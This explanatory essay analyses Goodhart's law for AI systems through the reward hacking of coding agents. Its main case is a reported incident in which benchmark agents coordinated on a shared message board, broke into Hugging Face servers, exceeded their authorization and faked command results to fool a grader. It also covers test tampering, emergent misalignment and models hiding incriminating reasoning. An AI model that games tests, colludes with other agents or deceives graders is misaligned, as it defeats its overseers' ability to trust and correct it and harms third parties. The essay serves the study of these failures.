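A coding agent is a language model that works on software by editing files, running commands and reading the results. People rarely have time to check all of its code, so they rely on automated tests, which run the code and compare its output with the right answer. Developers also use such tests in training, rewarding the model when its code passes. The goal G is software that works, and the proxy M is a passing test.

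GPT-4o could raise its ratings only through what it wrote to users, whereas a coding agent can often access the tests used to score it. Suppose a developer asks an agent for a function that sorts lists and tests it on three lists. The agent can write a proper sorting function, store the three right answers, or change the tests so that anything passes. All three approaches get the same score, but only the proper function will sort a fourth list. Storing the answers and changing the tests are both reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

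A pass is worth less on harder tasks. If an agent honestly solves a share s of its tasks and cheats its way to a pass on a share c of the rest, the share of its passes that are fake is

(1 − s)c / (s + (1 − s)c)

If an agent fakes a pass on 37.5% of the tasks it can't solve, fake passes make up about 9% of its passes when it can solve 80% of its tasks, and 60% when it can solve 20%. On an impossible task every pass is fake, so researchers often use impossible tasks to measure cheating.

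### How often agents cheat

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, found reward hacking increasingly evident in early and mid-2025, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). Asking models to work honestly did not reliably reduce it. In one comparison, a model cheated 80% of the time with the original prompt and 95% when asked to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* compared five models and found that OpenAI's o3 cheated by far the most, often after being told not to.

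In November 2025, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a study of what else a model learns when training rewards such shortcuts. They used environments from Anthropic's real model training. A model that learned to cheat in them also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to passing tests, such as sabotaging code for safety research. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment.

One remedy in the study, inoculation, is to tell the model during training that the shortcut is allowed, so that taking it does not teach the model to break rules in general. Mowshowitz, in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, writes that this sounds insane but probably works, and that it should also work on more capable models, though not fully on a sufficiently advanced one. Even if inoculation keeps cheating from leading to broader misbehavior, passing tests by cheating still does not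 show that the code works.

Developers now publish some cheating rates in system cards, which describe a new model's tests. The rates below come from Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, as summarized in *Reward Hacking*. All the tasks were impossible to complete honestly.

| Tasks | Model | Cheated, ordinary prompt | Cheated, prompt against hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
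| Coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less and followed instructions better, but progress has not been steady across the industry. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR found the model cheated more than any other public model it had tested. METR usually summarizes a model's ability as a time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it treated the cheating, and METR did not consider any estimate in that range reliable.

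OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* also reports that the model goes beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than its predecessor. After an incident in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it is authorized to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did.

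### The break-in at Hugging Face

That month OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It used a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a known flaw in a program to capture a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. The goal was to measure hacking skill accurately, and the proxy was the flag. About 95% of the agents later involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

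Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. The benchmark's creators put the impossible share higher, at 30% to 40%.

OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but on July 8 some began leaving messages in a shared software service. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files there by July 13. Only 22% of the benchmark's tasks were unsolved, but they made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed there.

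About 700 agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, that began on July 11. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories before Hugging Face shut them out on July 13. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19 and disclosed the incident two days later.

An earlier alert, on June 27, had led OpenAI's responders to agents that were using the same service as a message board during an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI now concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Anthropic and Meta have said that their models also hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

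### What the agents were looking for

When METR and OpenAI describe what the agents believed and wanted, they are referring to the agents' written reasoning, which is the text a model produces before it acts. That text may or may not reveal the agents' real goals.

According to this reasoning, the agents were trying to defeat a check that did not exist. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without attacking anything. Submitting that flag would have earned a perfect score, because OpenAI's grader did not check how an agent obtained it. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. Hundreds of them therefore worked on making fake successes look genuine. They were interested in Hugging Face mainly because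 it might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which could show how the grader worked.

METR had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
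| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The primary motive was the grader for about 60 of them, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. METR did not have time to check the labels carefully.

OpenAI's account puts more weight on stealing answers. OpenAI calls the behavior reward hacking and writes that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Hugging Face concluded, as quoted by the security company ZeroPath, that from the agent's point of view the intrusion was "an attempt to cheat the evaluation". All three agree that the agents were cheating, but the difference in emphasis matters for Goodhart's law. An agent can raise its score by copying an answer without having the skill or knowing anything about the grader, whereas an agent that studies the grader to deceive it is using knowledge of the proxy.

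OpenAI traced part of the behavior to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could query but not read. It found a way to read the library, copied it into its answer and received a reward, which made such behavior more likely. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, although its interface had no way to set one. It took control of the machine it was working on, changed the time there and was also rewarded. Both kinds of behavior became more common over training runs that led to the research model.

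OpenAI also varied how much reasoning agents could use on a task, and those allowed more were more likely to end up on the message board. Extra reasoning is a form of optimization pressure, since an agent that has run out of legitimate approaches can use it to look for ways to cheat.

### The first three questions

The agents changed test results without fixing the code. Manheim and Garrabrant call this an intervention on the metric itself, like cooling the thermometer, and therefore a causal failure, though other researchers label tampering differently. As with GPT-4o, training also works partly by selection, but in the library example it selected a way of intervening on the metric.

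Garrabrant's test supports the causal label. If a developer merely found programs that passed their tests, and no one had optimized them to do so, most would probably work. Some would still contain bugs that the tests missed, which is the ordinary regressional effect.

The third question, whether the goal falls as the proxy rises, has no good answer here because nobody has published a curve of real code quality against test scores for an agent under increasing pressure to pass. OpenAI writes that the message board took its models outside the conditions they had trained in, which sounds extremal. That explains why the agents behaved unusually, but it doesn't show that the flag was a good guide to skill at moderate scores and a bad one at high scores, since an agent can fake a pass on an easy task too.

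### When does an agent count as an adversary?

By definition, adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that has its own goal and acts on knowledge of the proxy. Two coding agents might both delete a failing test for different reasons. The first deletes it because training rewarded similar deletions, and would do so even if this now lowered its score. The second aims for a high score and deletes tests only where it expects the deletion to go undetected. The developer sees the same deletion in both cases, but the first is only a causal failure, while the second is also adversarial.

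An agent may also have misread the task while trying to do what the developer wants. Developers often tell agents to "make the tests pass", which, taken literally, permits editing the tests.

Agents might cheat out of habit, to get a high score, or because they misread the task. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by telling some agents that the grader checks only the final result, others that it also checks the method, and others that nobody will grade the work. An agent cheating out of habit would do so about equally often in all three conditions. An agent pursuing a high score would cheat most when only the result counts, and would stop, or hide it better, when the method counts too. An agent that had misread the task would stop once someone explained what the developer wanted. Researchers have begun testing whether training makes models seek reward, but the evidence on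 the cases here is less complete.

| Evidence | Written reasoning | Behavior when conditions change |
|---|---|---|
| METR on the July incident | Unedited, from about 1,300 runs | No experiment, but the agents responded to a check they only imagined |
| OpenAI on the July incident | Reviewed by OpenAI, with a few cases described | Infrastructure attacks can fall over 100-fold under the production setup |
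| Tests of Claude Mythos Preview | Not part of the published rates | Cheating falls after an instruction not to hack |

In Anthropic's tests, cheating by Claude Mythos Preview on coding tasks fell by almost half when the prompt ruled it out, so some of it may have come from uncertainty about what was acceptable. Misunderstanding doesn't easily explain the remaining 20%. It also doesn't easily explain the July attack, because ExploitGym's instructions told agents to use only the intended flaw and said that other approaches would fail. One agent reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", and METR found no case of an agent concluding that the attack was part of the task.

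The strongest evidence that the July agents were pursuing the score is that the agents on the board held back flags they expected a strict grader to reject, and looked for ways to deceive the grader. An agent trying only to capture a flag could have submitted the one it had, and an agent trying to follow the instructions would have given up. A fixed habit would not explain the behavior either, because the agents were responding to what they thought the grader would reward.

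A simple desire for points doesn't explain some of the agents' behavior. Agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs, so that others could learn about the grader. Many of these volunteers had already seen their flag and believed they would fail anyway, so they had little to lose. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Others helped with no apparent benefit to their own task. OpenAI trains its models to collaborate in some settings, and the agents may have treated requests from one another as instructions. Their behavior was still adversarial even when it wasn't selfish, because OpenAI did not share the goal of helping hundreds of other agents cheat.

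It is harder to judge how far to trust the written reasoning. OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on this text, which makes them less likely to learn to disguise it, and the agents in July wrote very openly about cheating. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) also describes experiments in which models used clues that they could exploit only by reasoning in writing, and an automated monitor almost always detected this from the text. A plan as long as the July attack would have been hard to carry out without leaving traces in the written reasoning.

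METR's three investigators had only six days at OpenAI and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. They found it adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential details. METR received free use of the model but no other payment.

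The two accounts also differ on how much tampering succeeded. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors receive. METR found faked command results in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave it, and all of these fakes were small, obvious trials. In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated grader, and METR found very little reasoning about deceiving people. No agent tried to alert a human, and only three to six considered it.

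This kind of evidence may get weaker. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it writes there. Astra's perfect result on the test built after the incident is an encouraging sign about its behavior, but if it does cheat, its reasoning will give investigators less evidence.

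Newer models also react more to signs of a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested two Anthropic models in an environment with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.1's cheating looks more like a habit, while Fable 5.2 seems to take account of what the environment measures. But the line mentioned no penalty for cheating, so Fable 5.2 may have taken it as a reminder of how it should behave. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

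The July incident can be called adversarial with fairly high confidence, because the agents knew they were outside their task, studied the grader and tried to deceive it. It was also at least partly a cobra effect, since OpenAI's own rewards had encouraged the cheating. Everyday coding shortcuts, such as storing an answer or editing a test, can safely be called causal, but there is too little evidence about motive to call them adversarial in general.

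A developer can respond to a causal failure by putting the tests out of the agent's reach or by no longer rewarding a particular shortcut, but an adversarial agent may then look for another way to manipulate its score. Keeping the proxy secret, as Garrabrant suggests, worked badly in this case. The agents did not know how OpenAI would grade them, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so at least partly to find out.

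### Tests and everyday use

The cheating rates from METR, peralice and the system cards come from tests, and those in Anthropic's November 2025 study come from a training experiment. None comes from customers using a coding product. The Hugging Face attack damaged another company's systems, but it began in an evaluation for which OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards.

Cheating may well be rarer in products. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. An automatic reviewer that OpenAI uses in its products would also have flagged many of the dangerous actions taken in July. Both results come from tests, and they concern attacks on infrastructure, which are much easier to notice than an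 edited test file.

A model that recognizes a test may behave better there than in ordinary work. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, and that Anthropic gives little indication of how the model's behavior changed as a result. Data from real use would help settle this. OpenAI now monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behavior whenever customers use it with tools, so it may soon be able to report how often an agent cheats in real work.

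## Whether the four categories separate the cases well

The table gives the label that fits each of the five cases best, its closest rival, and how much confidence the evidence supports.

| Case | Goal | Proxy | Kind of pressure | Best fit | Closest rival | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital risk score | Medical need | Predicted cost | Selecting the top few percent of a list | None (a bad measure from the start) | Regressional | Fairly high |
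| Chatbot Arena | Usefulness | Voters' preferences | Testing many versions and tuning for voters | Regressional for luck, causal for tuning | Adversarial for tuning | High for luck, moderate for tuning |
| Facebook's feed | Users' well-being | Points for comments and reactions | Re-sorting users' feeds | Causal | Adversarial | Moderate |
| GPT-4o update | Helping users | Users' ratings | Reinforcement learning | Causal | Wrong target from the start | Moderate |
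| Coding agents | Working software, or a true measure of skill | Passed tests and captured flags | Reinforcement learning and the agents' own search | Causal for everyday shortcuts, adversarial for the July break-in | Adversarial for shortcuts, causal for the break-in | Fairly high |

A good set of categories would give each case only one label, cover every case, and point to the right fix. The four Goodhart categories do badly on the first criterion and unevenly on the other two.

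### One case, several labels

Two of the five cases need two labels each, and nobody has ruled out rival labels for the other three. Manheim and Garrabrant expected this, writing that the forms "often occur together". Researchers also label the same behavior differently, which is a harder problem.

In *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, Krakovna and Kumar (2019) start from the steps between what a designer wants and what an AI agent does. The designer chooses a form for the objective, writes a particular reward in that form, and implements it in code, and each step can go wrong in a different way.

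- *Choosing the form.* Even the best reward that the form allows differs somewhat from what the designer wants. Krakovna and Kumar call this regressional.
- *Writing the reward.* In a boat race game, the designer wanted the boat to follow the track, but it scored more by circling and hitting the same reward blocks. They call this extremal, because the designer had written the reward with ordinary racing in mind.
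- *Running the code.* An agent earns reward for delivering diamonds and changes the reward function so that rocks count too. They call this tampering and class it as causal.

This scheme separates two shortcuts that Garrabrant's test classifies as causal. A coding agent that stores the right answers to three known tests exploits the tests as written, like the boat, so its failure is extremal. An agent that rewrites the tests is tampering with them, so its failure is causal.

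Gao and colleagues define the adversarial variant differently again, as the model actively manipulating the proxy, which seems to cover rewriting a test. But they add that the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak for adversarial strategies, so they may have meant only deliberate scheming, not all tampering. Krakovna and Kumar were unsure where the adversarial variant belonged, since an adversary can exploit a mismatch at any step.

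Gao and colleagues also use answer length to illustrate the extremal and causal effects. In their extremal example, longer answers are always better within the range of lengths in the training data but stop being better at lengths outside that range. In their causal example, informative answers tend to be both long and good, so length correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Both descriptions can be true of the same reward model. If the training answers run from 100 to 300 words, padding a 150-word answer to 250 words would reveal the causal failure, while the extremal failure would appear only in answers longer than 300 words.

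The causal example also includes *selecting* for length, which cannot produce a causal failure under Garrabrant's test. Suppose length and quality each equal informativeness plus independent noise, and that informativeness and the noise in length both have a variance of 1. An answer that is naturally 2 units longer than average then has an expected quality 1 unit above average. Choosing longer answers therefore improves expected quality, but only by half as much as it increases length. Padding an average answer to the same length doesn't improve its quality at all. This may be why Gao and colleagues treat the causal variant as a generalization of the regressional one and expect the two to look alike in their data.

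*The Compliance Gap* uses "regressional" for a correlation that breaks at the optimum. In the simplest regressional model, though, the correlation doesn't break, because the expected goal keeps rising with the proxy. The paper's own example looks more like extremal Goodhart. An AI system promises to read each file individually, and the reward depends on the promise but not on whether the system keeps it. Nine human raters could not reliably tell from the text alone whether it had. Krakovna and Kumar class rewards that leave out part of an agent's behavior as extremal, such as a reward that is unaffected by a broken vase.

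Garrabrant's definition of the causal variant changed too. In his *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), the failure occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated because the goal causes the proxy or a third factor causes both, and someone then raises the proxy in another way. The 2018 paper with Manheim also considers a regulator who overlooks the third factor. If general ability produces both high test results and good work, a company that picks the top scorers will still get good workers, but among applicants of equal ability, test results don't predict the quality of their work. Manheim and Garrabrant classify overlooking the third factor as regressional or extremal if the company only selects applicants, and reserve the causal label for interventions.

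The two versions are more similar than they seem, because the 2017 post already stated that causal Goodhart effects disappear when cases are only sampled. But the later version emphasizes the kind of action rather than the kind of correlation, and it is often unclear whether training a model counts as selection or intervention.

The labels can also apply at more than one level. Training might produce a model with its own objective. Krakovna and Kumar note that this objective can differ from the designer's in any of the four ways, and they classify a deceptive model as a case of adversarial Goodhart.

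### Two objections and Manheim's reply

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that regressional effects are not Goodhart effects, and would keep the name for failures beyond the error that any imperfect correlation makes unavoidable. Its example is height in basketball. Height was an imperfect guide to ability before anyone selected for it, and it is no worse a guide among very tall players. If ability keeps rising with height, height is still a good measure.

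Selection biases the published score upwards, even though the critic is right that it leaves the average relationship between proxy and goal unchanged in this example. If a developer tests one version of a model on Chatbot Arena, its score is about as likely to be too high as too low. If the developer tests 27 equally good versions with 3,000 votes each and publishes only the highest score, that score will be 13 points too high on average. The voting works the same way in both cases, so the bias comes entirely from choosing the winner. This seems enough to call it a Goodhart effect, though a mild one. Garrabrant considers the regressional variant by far the most benign.

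The critic also found "adversarial" too broad, but later asked only for it to be subdivided. One possible subdivision is an incentive that works overall but sometimes rewards the wrong behavior. Suppose people pay 10% tax on incomes up to $100,000, and 15% on their whole income if they earn more. Someone who earns $100,000 keeps $90,000, but someone who earns $101,000 keeps only $85,850. Another possible subdivision is corrupted information, in which an agent finds it easier to deceive its employer than to do the job, as when executives inflate their company's reported earnings to collect a bonus.

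The cases support this objection. Publishers on Facebook wrote angrier posts, but people did comment on them, so Facebook's count was correct. The July agents, by contrast, worked on faking the record of what they had done. Facebook could respond by changing the weight of a comment, but changing the value of a flag would do little to stop agents from faking the evidence behind it.

Manheim replied to the post that all failures involving several agents are really single-agent failures, which arise because the agents have misaligned goals or coordinate badly. He also conceded that the adversarial variant was less clear than the others. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, had already proposed a finer division:

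- *Accidental steering*: several agents together push a system somewhere that at least one of them did not expect.
- *Coordination failure*: agents with compatible goals get in each other's way.
- *Adversarial optimization*: an agent exploits what it knows about how its victim chooses.
- *Input spoofing and filtering*: an agent feeds its victim false data or hides true data.
- *Goal co-option*: an agent takes control of the system that its victim runs on or relies on.

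Overfishing is one of Manheim's examples of accidental steering. Suppose a fish population collapses once the total catch passes 100 tons, and three fleets that cannot see each other's catches take 40 tons each. Their combined catch of 120 tons causes a collapse that no fleet wanted or would have caused alone.

These distinctions fit the cases better than "adversarial" alone. BuzzFeed complained about the posts that Facebook's ranking rewarded, so it looks less like an adversary than like one of many publishers who together made the feed angrier than some of them wanted. An agent that fakes command results spoofs its grader's inputs, while one that rewrites a test takes over part of the scoring system.

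If Manheim is right, the adversarial label never explains by itself how a proxy failed, so each adversarial case needs a second label. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) goes further by leaving out motive and treating reward hacking as a property of the evaluator, not the agents. It defines the gap as the difference between the evaluator's score and true quality. This is a sensible way to measure a fixed evaluator, but it is less useful for predicting what happens after a developer repairs the evaluator, because that depends on whether the agent is pursuing a high score or acting from habit.

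### Gaming or improvement

People who know the rule used to judge them sometimes respond as its designer hoped. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes improvement, in which the response advances the designer's goal, from gaming, in which it raises only the prediction.

Their main example is a company that screens software engineers partly by the code they have contributed to public, open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who contribute more to get hired are improving. If good engineers merely tend to contribute more, the extra contributions raise applicants' scores without improving their skill. Records of past applicants may look the same in both cases.

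Even a complete causal diagram does not always settle the matter, because people's costs matter too. Suppose practice improves skill, skill improves a test result, and a company hires on the test result alone. Applicants can also raise the result directly by cramming. Let p be the change in practice and t the change in the test result. In a version of Miller and colleagues' model, each applicant chooses p and t to maximize

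t − ½(1.25p² + 1.25t² + 2cpt)

where c describes how the two efforts affect each other's cost. The best choice is p = −c and t = 1.25, for c = 0.75 or c = −0.75. If c is −0.75, practice makes it cheaper to raise the result, and applicants' practice and skill both rise by 0.75. If c is +0.75, both fall by 0.75. The company sees the same 1.25-point rise in test results either way.

Miller and colleagues prove that anyone who can reliably design rules that lead people to improve must also have solved a problem of causal inference. The proof supposes a procedure that either finds such a rule or reports that none exists. To learn whether A causes B or B causes A, one asks the procedure for a rule that improves B when people can change only A. If it finds one, A causes B; otherwise, B causes A. Repeating this for each linked pair gives the direction of every link, which observational data alone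 generally cannot determine. The proof assumes that one already knows which pairs are linked, and that changing a cause can always improve its effect.

Good incentives are still possible under the theorem, since experiments can reveal causes. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) describes a method in which an institution refits its formula after each round of responses. People's attempts to raise their scores serve as experiments. In a linear model, the institution can eventually recover the true effect of each feature, even if the features are correlated.

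Anyone who sorts real cases faces the same causal problem. Publishers who chased comments may have been gaming Facebook's ranking or improving the feed, depending on how comments affect readers. Facebook had not established that effect when it chose its weights. Much of the uncertainty in the table of cases therefore comes from missing experiments, and better definitions would not remove it.

Some of the difficulty in classifying cases comes from disagreement about the goal. Miller and colleagues note that people usually judge whether a response is "gaming" or "improvement" from the point of view of whoever runs the system. A company that wants people to enjoy talking to its chatbot will see a livelier version as an improvement, while someone who wants to know which model gives better answers may see it as gaming.

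### Cases without a label

Manheim deliberately excludes failures like the hospital score, in which systems learn unacceptable behavior from biased data or make no attempt at fairness. He calls these "more basic failures of system design".

*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) includes such failures in its review of Goodhart's law. One example is a stroke-prediction model whose best predictors included accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, none of which is a plausible cause of strokes. The medical records could show only who had received a diagnosis, so the model had largely learned to predict who uses health care. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition would exclude this case because the records were a poor guide to strokes even before any optimization. Their narrower definition has a practical advantage because it leaves out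 measures that were wrong from the start, which optimizing less hard cannot fix.

A measure can also go wrong later without anyone optimizing it. Google Flu Trends estimated flu in the US from how often people searched for certain terms. In February 2013 it was reported to be predicting more than double the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness that the US health authorities reported. Its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. In *The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) mainly suspect changes to Google's own search engine, which had begun to suggest related searches and to show possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. They call changes by the operator "blue team" dynamics. "Red team" attacks, in which outsiders manipulate the data, did not seem to be a problem here. None of the four variants fits the blue-team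 explanation well, because Google changed its search engine to serve its customers and its business, not to raise the flu estimate. An earlier flaw was regressional, because Google had picked the best matches for 1,152 data points from 50 million search terms, which selects for coincidence.

A rival scheme covers all of these cases. In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz describes work at the research group Convergence Analysis that treats every Goodhart failure as a mistaken picture of cause and effect. The picture can be wrong about *structure* (what affects what), *function* (how much, and in what pattern) or *randomness* (how chance factors vary). Causal Goodhart is a structure error, and extremal Goodhart is a kind of function error. A planner makes a randomness error by preparing for mild accidents when very severe ones are fairly common.

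The scheme also sorts errors by why the picture was wrong. It may have been wrong from the start or gone out of date, or the planner's own action may have made it wrong. Three kinds of error and three reasons give nine combinations.

In this scheme, the hospital score had a structure error from the start, because the designers overlooked access to care as a cause of spending. Facebook's assumption that comments show a benefit to the reader was also a structure error from the start, and it explains the harm from re-sorting existing posts. The publishers' response is harder to classify. Mateusz classes adversarial Goodhart as a change in the environment between learning and acting, but Facebook's own action prompted the publishers' response, so the third reason fits at least as well. Google Flu Trends is a simpler example of a picture that went out of date.

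The hospital now has a label, but Facebook gets the same one for re-sorting its feed, even though the hospital only selected patients, while Facebook changed what people saw and so provoked some of the comments it then counted. The scheme also gives little weight to motive. A search engine changing its suggestions and an agent learning to deceive a grader can both count as changes in the environment.

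The two schemes also define failure differently. For Mateusz, a Goodhart failure occurs only if a planner's result falls short of expectations and the planner should have acted otherwise. By that definition, a planner who builds windmills knowing exactly how much they will slow the wind has not failed. Manheim and Garrabrant still count this case as a causal Goodhart effect.

### Whether the label leads to the right repair

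The regressional label works well for luck on Chatbot Arena, because it rightly implies that fresh votes will correct the winner's score. It would have been less helpful at the hospital. Discounting high scores would not have changed the order of the patients, and only the general advice to find a better proxy suggests predicting illness instead of cost.

The right fix for GPT-4o depends on whether its failure was extremal or causal. If it was extremal, OpenAI could keep training on users' ratings at a lower weight. If it was causal, and Meta's results with heart reactions carry over, giving the ratings any weight would make the model somewhat less helpful. OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which changes the proxy and could help in either case, so the promise doesn't show which explanation OpenAI believes.

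The causal category is too coarse for coding agents because it groups together failures that need different fixes. Making the test files read-only stops an agent from rewriting them, but an agent that can still read them can store the answers in its code. Running the code on new tests exposes stored answers, but doesn't help if the agent can edit the results. Krakovna and Kumar's division handles this better. They recommend changing the system so that the agent gains nothing by tampering, and taking a badly written reward less literally, for example by adding a penalty for side effects.

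Wang and colleagues also separate the two shortcuts, by sorting reward hacking according to what the model exploits:

- surface features of an answer, such as its length or flattery;
- gaps in what the grader can check, such as whether the model worked out an answer or memorized it;
- the biases of the grader itself;
- the tools, logs and tests around the model.

This scheme does not cover the hospital case, because no model there was optimizing a reward. But a developer who has to repair a trained model may learn more from knowing where the flaw is than from knowing which Goodhart variant it belongs to.

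The adversarial label is useful mainly for ruling out repairs that would work in the other categories. Manheim points out that limiting optimization can keep a system from exploiting others, but does not protect it from agents that exploit it. Suppose a developer chooses at random from the top 10% of 1,000 options, which is a form of quantilization. If an adversary has planted 100 of them, each designed to outscore every honest option, the developer will always pick a planted one. Choosing from the top 20% would still produce a planted option half the time.

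Some safeguards can be used without deciding which of the four categories a problem belongs to. Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several metrics without combining them into a single score, adding qualitative accounts, and involving the people whom the system affects. One of their examples is a target for waiting times in emergency departments at hospitals in England. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said this was true for them.

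Fixing the problem still required knowing how it arose. Some hospitals had kept patients waiting in ambulances, so measuring waiting times from the ambulance's arrival would help. Others had canceled scheduled operations to free staff for the emergency department, and measuring waiting times accurately would not reveal this. A second source of information also helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update, for example, but the company released it anyway.

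### Classes or mechanisms

The four variants work better as mechanisms, the word Garrabrant used for them in 2017, than as classes of failure, because mechanisms can combine. For example, a developer can gain from both luck and tuning on Chatbot Arena, and each needs a different fix. Treating the variants as classes would force us to choose one explanation.

The adversarial label describes who acted, and the other three describe how the proxy failed, so a full description of a case needs both. In the July break-in, agents whose aim OpenAI did not share tried to earn credit for flags by a route that bypassed hacking skill. Many publishers on Facebook also had their own aims, but they raised the proxy by drawing real comments. It also helps to ask whether the gap between the proxy and the goal existed before anyone optimized, so that the description can cover cases like the hospital score.

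A description with enough parts can fit almost anything, so this approach is testable only if each mechanism yields a prediction about what a particular change would do. For example, collecting new votes should remove an error due to luck but leave the effects of tuning in place.

Mechanisms can also reinforce each other, and then no division of the effect between them is correct. In the hypothetical example of hostile posts on Facebook, the ranking and the publishers' response together raised the hostile share of the feed from 10% to 40%. Undoing either one alone would bring it down to 20%. Whichever Facebook undid first would therefore remove 20 of the 30 added percentage points, and undoing the other would remove the remaining 10.

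## What theory and experiments show as optimization increases

Nobody has published a curve showing how the goal changes as optimization increases for any of the five cases. Mathematical models can produce such a curve exactly, and experiments can approximate one by using an AI model in place of the human judge. In both, optimizing a proxy harder sometimes keeps helping, sometimes stops helping and sometimes does serious harm. Much depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed.

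### One extreme error

If the goal and the error are independent and both follow bell curves, the expected goal rises in proportion to the proxy. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, show how much this result depends on the bell curve. They keep the model M = G + error, with the error independent of the goal, and select the options whose M exceeds a rising threshold. The outcome depends on the error's tail, meaning how fast the probability shrinks as errors get larger.

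- If the error is light-tailed, as under a bell curve, the expected goal keeps rising, without limit if the goal itself has none.
- If the error is heavy-tailed and the goal has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected goal eventually falls back to its average over all options, as if nobody had selected at all.

Thomas and Kwa call the second outcome catastrophic Goodhart. It happens because a high total of heavy-tailed values usually comes from one extreme value. If the goal and the error follow the same bell curve, a high total is most likely to be split evenly between them. The pattern is different if both have a probability density proportional to 1/(1 + x⁴). For a total of 4, a split of 4 and 0 is about as likely as 2 and 2, but for a total of 20, a split of 20 and 0 is 625 times as likely as 10 and 10. If the goal has a lighter tail than the error, the extreme value is nearly always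 the error. The goal can then take any of its usual values, so its average is ordinary.

A simplified example shows the rise and fall. Suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and an automatic grader measures quality exactly, except that one answer in a thousand triggers a bug that adds 100 points.

| Minimum score | Average quality without the bug | Average quality with the bug |
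|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.53 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 2.37 | 2.27 |
| 3 | 3.28 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 4.23 | 0.13 |

With a minimum score of 2, only 4% of the selected answers are there because of the bug, but with a minimum score of 4, 97% are. A threshold above 100 would start to select for quality again, because the bug always adds the same amount. If the errors had a true heavy tail instead, there would be no largest error, so quality would not recover.

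*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the follow-up post with the proofs, gives exact conditions. The error must be "subexponential", which means that two errors add up to a very large number about twice as often as a single error reaches it, so a large sum almost always contains one large error. The goal's tail must also be lighter than the error's by more than a linear factor. If the goal's tail is heavier by the same margin, selection finds extreme values of the goal instead. The post also proves that with independent error, the expected goal never falls below its average, so selection can become useless but not worse than a random choice.

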